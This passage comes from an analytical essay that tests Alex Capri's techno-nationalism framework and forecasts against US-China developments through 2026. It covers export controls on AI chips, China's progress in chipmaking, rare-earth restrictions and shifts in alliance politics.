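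Capri expects the American response to lead to a reorganization of trade, and he rejects the idea that globalization is ending. He told ECIPE that critical supply chains would split between China and Russia on one side and the G7 countries and their partners on the other. His 2020 paper on decoupling had already separated critical technologies from ordinary trade. He now divides trade into three layers:

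- Strategic goods, such as advanced chips, whose supply chains will continue to split.
- A gray zone of thousands of dual-use technologies, which companies trade in large volumes until a government intervenes.
- Ordinary goods, such as food, drinks and cheap electronics, which keep flowing because few people care where they come from.

The gray zone is the most useful part of the scheme for companies. Washington can add a customer to the Entity List overnight, and Capri thinks a crisis over Taiwan, the South China Sea or Ukraine could set off many such decisions at once. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described American policy as a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that this meant cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance and permitting broader trade. Sullivan's phrase suggests that companies know what is restricted,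 but Capri's gray zone covers business that might be restricted later.

Nvidia's data-center chips are an example. In August 2022 Washington banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which put them in the strategic layer. Nvidia then designed two slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. According to CSET (2023), a research center at Georgetown University, they fell just below the limit that the October 2022 rules set on networking speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. They were gray-zone goods, legal to sell but close to the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced networking speed with performance density, a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size, and the new rules covered both products. The same chips had moved from the gray zone to the strategic layer in about a year.

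Even in the strategic layer, the separation is less complete than the rules suggest. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Nvidia chips have reached China through unofficial sellers, and that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips, possibly including regular location checks. Capri told ECIPE that he saw a large business opportunity in tools of this kind, which trace goods and verify their end users.

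Capri does not estimate how large each layer is or give a rule for sorting goods among them. Bateman, in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), asked whether a "partial" separation meant cutting 15 percent of the technological ties between the two countries or 85 percent, and which technologies would fall on each side of the line. Capri's three layers fit a future in which the strategic layer is small and stable, but also a very different one in which it absorbs most of the gray zone.

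### Testing the framework

Capri's definition excludes very little, because governments nearly always justify spending on technology by at least one of its three aims, usually economic strength. The six elements do not narrow it much, because they include both restrictions on rivals and cooperation with allies. The definition still excludes pure laissez-faire, research for its own sake, and cooperation open to everyone, including rivals. Capri supports something close to such open cooperation in his 2026 essay, where he proposes the physics laboratory CERN, which many countries fund and run together, as a model for governing AI.

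Other writers have defined techno-nationalism more usefully. In *Beyond Technonationalism*, Ibata-Arens uses the term for state-led strategic investment in new technologies that a government sees as key to national security. She places countries on a scale from Japan's closed system to Singapore's open one, which at least lets her compare how techno-nationalist they are. *Taming Techno-Nationalism* (2021), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, starts from the same three-part belief as Capri. But it separates that belief from the policies it encourages, above all treating access to technology as a zero-sum game, so a government could hold the belief and still share its research.

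Capri (2020) used a narrower definition in *US-China Techno-Nationalism and the Decoupling of Innovation*, calling techno-nationalism a form of mercantilist behavior. Under that definition, an export control aimed at a rival would count, but a subsidy that foreign companies could also claim probably would not. The 2020 definition is better for deciding what counts as techno-nationalism, though it would leave less room for chapters on subjects like climate infrastructure.

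The hybrid cold war also differs in kind from the other five elements, which are all government actions. Capri called it an "ongoing backdrop" to the rest when he spoke to ECIPE, and he left it out when he listed the elements for the US-ASEAN Business Council. Treating it as an element makes the argument circular, because export controls then count as evidence of a cold war that is supposed to explain them. He could fix this by making espionage, hacking and disinformation the sixth element and leaving the cold war as the setting. His material on stealth technology already fits that sixth element.

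It is harder to say what evidence would count against the framework. Capri can explain a fall in US-China trade as decoupling and a rise as the "paradox" of rivals who depend on each other, which has its own section in the book. When ITIF's hosts asked whether China wanted dominance or only self-sufficiency, he instead asked whether the two powers could coexist while competing, and said "we don't know".

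Capri's best answer is in the three layers. They imply that governments will split the supply chains for strategic goods and mostly leave ordinary goods alone, which could turn out to be false. In April 2025 he also told ITIF that supply chains for the twelve technologies would be much more separate within about five years. If Chinese companies are still legally buying the best American AI chips in large numbers in 2030, he will have been wrong about the most important of the twelve. If governments have split the trade in ordinary goods as thoroughly as the trade in chips, the three-layer description will have been wrong.

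This would be a fair test only if Capri said in advance which goods belong in which layer. Otherwise he could move an American chip to the gray zone whenever Washington licensed its sale, and still count his forecast as correct. His treatment of food shows how easily goods can change category. He gave ITIF food and drinks as examples of goods that hardly anyone worries about, but the book has a chapter on food security and techno-nationalism, with sections on protectionism and on moving food supply chains to friendly countries.

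## Reception of the book and its forecasts since 2024

Capri's book has had few reviews. The New Zealand bookseller Book Hero shows two reviews and 15 ratings from Goodreads, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Robert Huggins reviewed the book in the academic journal *Regional Studies* in 2025. Most of the other published opinions come from friendly interviewers.

In April 2025 Atkinson told ITIF's listeners that the book was "almost like an encyclopedia" and that they could read the five chapters that interested them and keep the rest for reference. Fredrik Erixon, the host of ECIPE's podcast, called it a scholarly work and not a policy handbook. Ted Osius, who interviewed Capri for the US-ASEAN Business Council, called it "superb". Capri also discussed it with two trade specialists on another podcast, CSIS's *Techno-Nationalism with Alex Capri*.

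These hosts mostly praised the book's range and clarity, and they rarely challenged Capri on the argument. Osius said Capri must have had "incredible sources" for the chapter on the bin Laden raid. When Capri named WikiLeaks, Osius moved on, although the diplomatic cables WikiLeaks published end before the raid.

The Asian Century Institute published a long summary in November 2025. The institute accepts Capri's framework and adds its own complaint that the Trump administration was cutting money for research and universities, two of America's main advantages. It also repeats his view that China may be decades behind in the most advanced chips.

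### Rival views

Atkinson disagreed with Capri about how the contest will end. Capri thought a long and messy coexistence was possible, while Atkinson called the contest a "mixed martial arts battle to the death" that the two countries could avoid only by dividing up some markets. For example, the West could protect Boeing and Airbus at home and leave the Chinese market to Comac, the Chinese planemaker. ITIF wants Washington to lead a bloc of allies that would drop tariffs on one another and jointly constrain China's strategic industries.

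Events up to December 2026 fit Capri's view better. In 2025 each government found out how badly the other could hurt its industries, and both backed away from some of their harshest measures. But they coexist because each can threaten the other, and that could end once either side finds other suppliers.

The Dutch policy paper *Taming Techno-Nationalism* objects to techno-nationalism as a whole, arguing that it damages Europe's prosperity and military capacity. Like Capri, however, it would have a small country adopt some techno-nationalist policies to protect itself from those of other countries. It recommends public money for strategic projects, such as a factory that Intel was considering in the Benelux countries. When Erixon asked what an open economy should do, Capri advised governments to plan for supply disruptions and war, and to subsidize new supply chains.

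### China's self-sufficiency in chips

In 2021 Capri thought China might be decades away from its target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025. In 2024 Chinese companies provided only 33 percent of domestic supply, according to Nikkei figures reported by the market researcher TrendForce (2026). Thirteen Chinese industry executives have since proposed a target of 80 percent for 2030.

It is harder to tell how fast China is catching up. Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* puts the output of Chinese-owned companies at about 6.6 percent of the country's chip consumption in 2021. A rise to 33 percent in three years would be remarkably fast, so the two figures probably measure different things. A 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？*, puts Chinese companies' share of world chip sales at 6 percent. If China still buys about 35 percent of the world's chips, as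 it did in 2021, those companies could meet at most 17 percent of its needs, even if they sold everything at home.

The same article gives the Chinese industry's 2025 revenue as $240 billion, nearly double the 2020 figure. That total adds the revenue of designers, factories and packaging plants, so it can count one chip's value several times. Capri was right that China would miss the target, but "decades away" looks too pessimistic if Nikkei's figure is accurate.

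Capri was also right about older chips, where he had seen China making rapid progress in 2021. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026 and raised their prices.

His forecast of a glut in memory chips has been less accurate. Memory prices slumped in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 demand from AI data centers had made memory scarce. Li (2026) reports in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* that the AI boom was sharply raising Chinese chip companies' profits, whereas a glut would lower them. Capri had also warned that the Commerce Department might put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List, which it did in December 2022.

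### The 10-to-15-year lead

In February 2025 Capri estimated that the United States and a few friendly countries probably had a 10-to-15-year lead in the supply chains for the world's most advanced chips. Later that year he told ECIPE that China was years, "possibly decades", away from mastering them.

Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor launched in late 2025, suggests a smaller lead. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports a teardown showing that SMIC made the chip with N+3, an improved version of its 7-nanometer process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that N+3 matches the density of N6, TSMC's process of the same 7-nanometer generation. TSMC was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei in 2020, so SMIC was roughly five years behind by this measure. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*,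 cites an estimate that the processor performed like one from a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

SMIC managed this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the ASML equipment that prints the finest patterns. It used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and printed the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. Large chips are affected most, because they are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole chip. If 80 percent of one-square-centimeter chips worked and defects fell at random, only about 17 percent of chips eight times that size would work.

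TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges SMIC's N+3 process unsuitable for data-center AI chips, which are much larger than phone chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that China's several hundred DUV machines will print millions of high-end silicon dies in 2026, which Huawei will assemble into AI processors. Both could be right if SMIC makes the AI chips with an older process that it has had more time to perfect. Even then, China would be short of AI chips. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that Huawei can produce only hundreds of thousands of its best chips, while Nvidia produces millions.

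Capri's estimate holds up better for lithography machines. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China would have advanced lithography by 2030. Germany's Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, had just said a Chinese EUV machine was about 15 years away. As 凤凰网 points out, Huang did not specify EUV, so the two may have meant different machines. Both companies also have a business interest in their forecasts. Huang wants to sell chips to China, which is easier if Washington thinks China will soon have its own chips, and Zeiss benefits if investors think nobody can copy its mirrors.

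Chinese companies are making progress with most other equipment. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that their tools made up about 35 percent of the equipment installed in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Their share was only 18 percent in lithography, mostly in less demanding machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai began making a more capable type of DUV machine in July 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 the next.

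Under Capri's estimate, the lead would last only until somebody built the missing machines or found another way to make advanced chips on a large scale. SMIC has another way, repeated printing, but it has not yet worked on a large enough scale to close the gap. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls under Biden, said in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that China was "a couple of generations behind". A lead of 10 to 15 years is plausible for EUV machines but too long for the chips themselves.

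### Chip factories in the United States

Capri predicted in 2021 that $50 billion of public money would raise the US share of world chipmaking capacity from 12 percent to about 15 percent. Congress approved roughly that amount in 2022. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that the share would rise from 10 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2032. The projected gain is close to the one Capri expected, but it starts from a lower share.

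His 2021 paper also listed the companies' own schedules. TSMC's 5-nanometer plant in Arizona was due to open by 2024 and began volume production late that year with an improved version of the process. Samsung's Texas plant was due in the third quarter of 2023 and missed that date by more than two years. Capri had doubted that TSMC could easily make its most advanced chips in Arizona, and the Belfer Center later noted that no American factory could yet match Taiwan's best. Intel has since begun shipping processors made with 18A, its most advanced process, so the gap may have narrowed.

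These plants support what Capri wrote about reshoring. They support what he wrote about innovation mercantilism less strongly, because Trump called on Congress to end the CHIPS and Science Act and suggested that tariffs of up to 100 percent would bring in factories instead. Capri's framework assumes that governments will compete by spending on technology, so it applies less well to a president who prefers to make foreign companies pay.

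### Chinese AI since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 that made many people question how much AI depends on the best chips. Capri was cautious, saying that DeepSeek had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia chips and had trained its model on the output of ChatGPT, a technique called distillation. But he thought that if countries such as Malaysia could follow its example and do without advanced chips, it would be a "game changer" that reduced Washington's leverage.

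Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide has since risen, from about 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026, according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). FDD Action campaigns for tighter controls on China, so it has a reason to emphasize the increase. The figure also measures use, which depends heavily on price, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones.

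This has weakened one kind of American leverage. Anyone can download and run an open Chinese model, and the US government cannot withdraw it. A government that runs one no longer depends on an American AI company, but it still needs chips, and more of them as more people use the model. Capri's condition was that countries could do without advanced chips, but even Chinese developers still want as many as they can get. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, but slowing a rival down can still be valuable.

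### Allies and tariffs

Capri told ITIF in April 2025 that the second Trump administration's "abandonment" of work with allies on technology and security had surprised him. He hoped that industry and Trump's wealthy donors would push the president back toward cooperation. In 2020 he had expected the United States and the European Union to set aside their tariff disputes, a forecast that failed badly. ITIF's *Liberation Day Tariffs Miss the Real Target* (2025) criticized the April 2025 tariffs for hitting allies and competitors alike just when Washington needed partners against China.

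This is the most serious problem for Capri's account of tech diplomacy. Washington has not given up such diplomacy entirely. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies in March 2026 to offer complete packages of AI technology for export. But Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration pressures allies to adopt American AI systems and does little to cooperate with them on innovation or enforcement. Capri's definition of tech diplomacy includes such export deals, but his forecast of two blocs also requires allies to agree on what to withhold from China. They have less reason to agree if Washington treats them as customers rather than partners.

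Capri made two different forecasts about US allies. He told ITIF that Europe, Canada and others might try to revive rules-based free trade without the United States. He told ECIPE that the G7 countries would stay together in critical supply chains and that transatlantic ties would hold in the long run. Both forecasts can be right only if Europe trusts the United States with its chip supply during a dispute between them over ordinary trade.

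Tariffs on China had passed 100 percent when Capri spoke to ITIF. Atkinson called this "90% decoupling", but Capri thought the two governments might still make a deal and lower the tariffs. Capri's forecast proved more accurate. Trump lowered the tariffs after China restricted mineral exports, and the Supreme Court later limited the president's power to impose certain tariffs. These events also fit Capri's 2020 claim that export controls would change supply chains more than tariffs would.

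However, the episode fits poorly with his three layers of trade. The tariffs covered cheap consumer goods, which he had put in the bottom layer because hardly anyone cares where they come from, but for some weeks their origin mattered a great deal to the US government.

### Rare earths and the reversal on chip sales

Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, explains that China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to US tariffs and chip controls. In late September the US extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls* cites an estimate that this raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,400 to 20,000. On October 9 China announced much wider export controls.

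Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* explains how the controls worked. One part covered foreign products containing more than a certain amount of Chinese rare earths, much like the American de minimis rule. Another covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the foreign direct product rule that had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Jacob Gunter of MERICS, a German research institute on China, said the controls mirrored Washington's methods "quite clearly". At the end of October, The New York Times (2025) reported that China had paused the controls.

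Supply-chain weaponization explains this well, and Capri had some warning of it. China banned exports of some rare-earth processing technology in December 2023, before his book came out, according to CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. Risse (2025), in *A Widening Net*, traces the legal basis to China's 2020 export control law. Capri discussed American dependence on Chinese processing in February 2025, but he treated it as a reason to reshore, not as a weapon China could use to force Washington to retreat.

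The success of the weapon is also hard to reconcile with Capri's account of where power comes from. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) describes the minerals as "barely lucrative or even unprofitable" inputs that every industry needs. Richer countries willingly left their production to China. Capri's twelve power multipliers are mostly advanced technologies developed through expensive research, but a country can have most of them and still lose a confrontation over magnets.

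Washington did retreat after the mineral restrictions. Trump again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, and later the much more powerful H200. PYMNTS reports that the H200 licenses came with a 25 percent tariff, testing in the United States and limits on volume. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the change to fear of China's rare-earth controls and warns that Washington may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm.

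By 2021 Capri no longer expected Washington to loosen its rules, and in his three-layer model strategic goods would become steadily more separate. The H200 chip instead moved from the strategic layer back into the gray zone, and the US government took a share of the proceeds. His forecast of much greater separation within about five years runs to 2030, so it could still prove correct. But the outcome now depends on what each government can extract from the other as well as on how strategic a technology is.

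The truce also affected foreign companies that produce in China for the Chinese market. In early 2026, Washington gave TSMC a license to ship American chipmaking tools to its Chinese factories, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China a Confusing Cocktail*. TSMC is well ahead of its Chinese competitors, as Capri's strategy for such companies requires, but its Chinese factories now depend on permission from Washington.

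### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which gave them computing power without imports. Estevez had expected no major change to US export controls in 2026 because of the deal between Trump and Xi, but the truce left more room for new restrictions than he thought.

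The rule supports Capri's idea of a semiconductor-AI nexus. In Malaysia, which Capri uses as an example, a data center's owner may now need American permission to serve a large Chinese customer, even if the chips stay in the data center.

A Business Times report also bears on what Capri said about DeepSeek. Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If Moonshot is right, Washington still has leverage over Chinese AI developers, even after DeepSeek.
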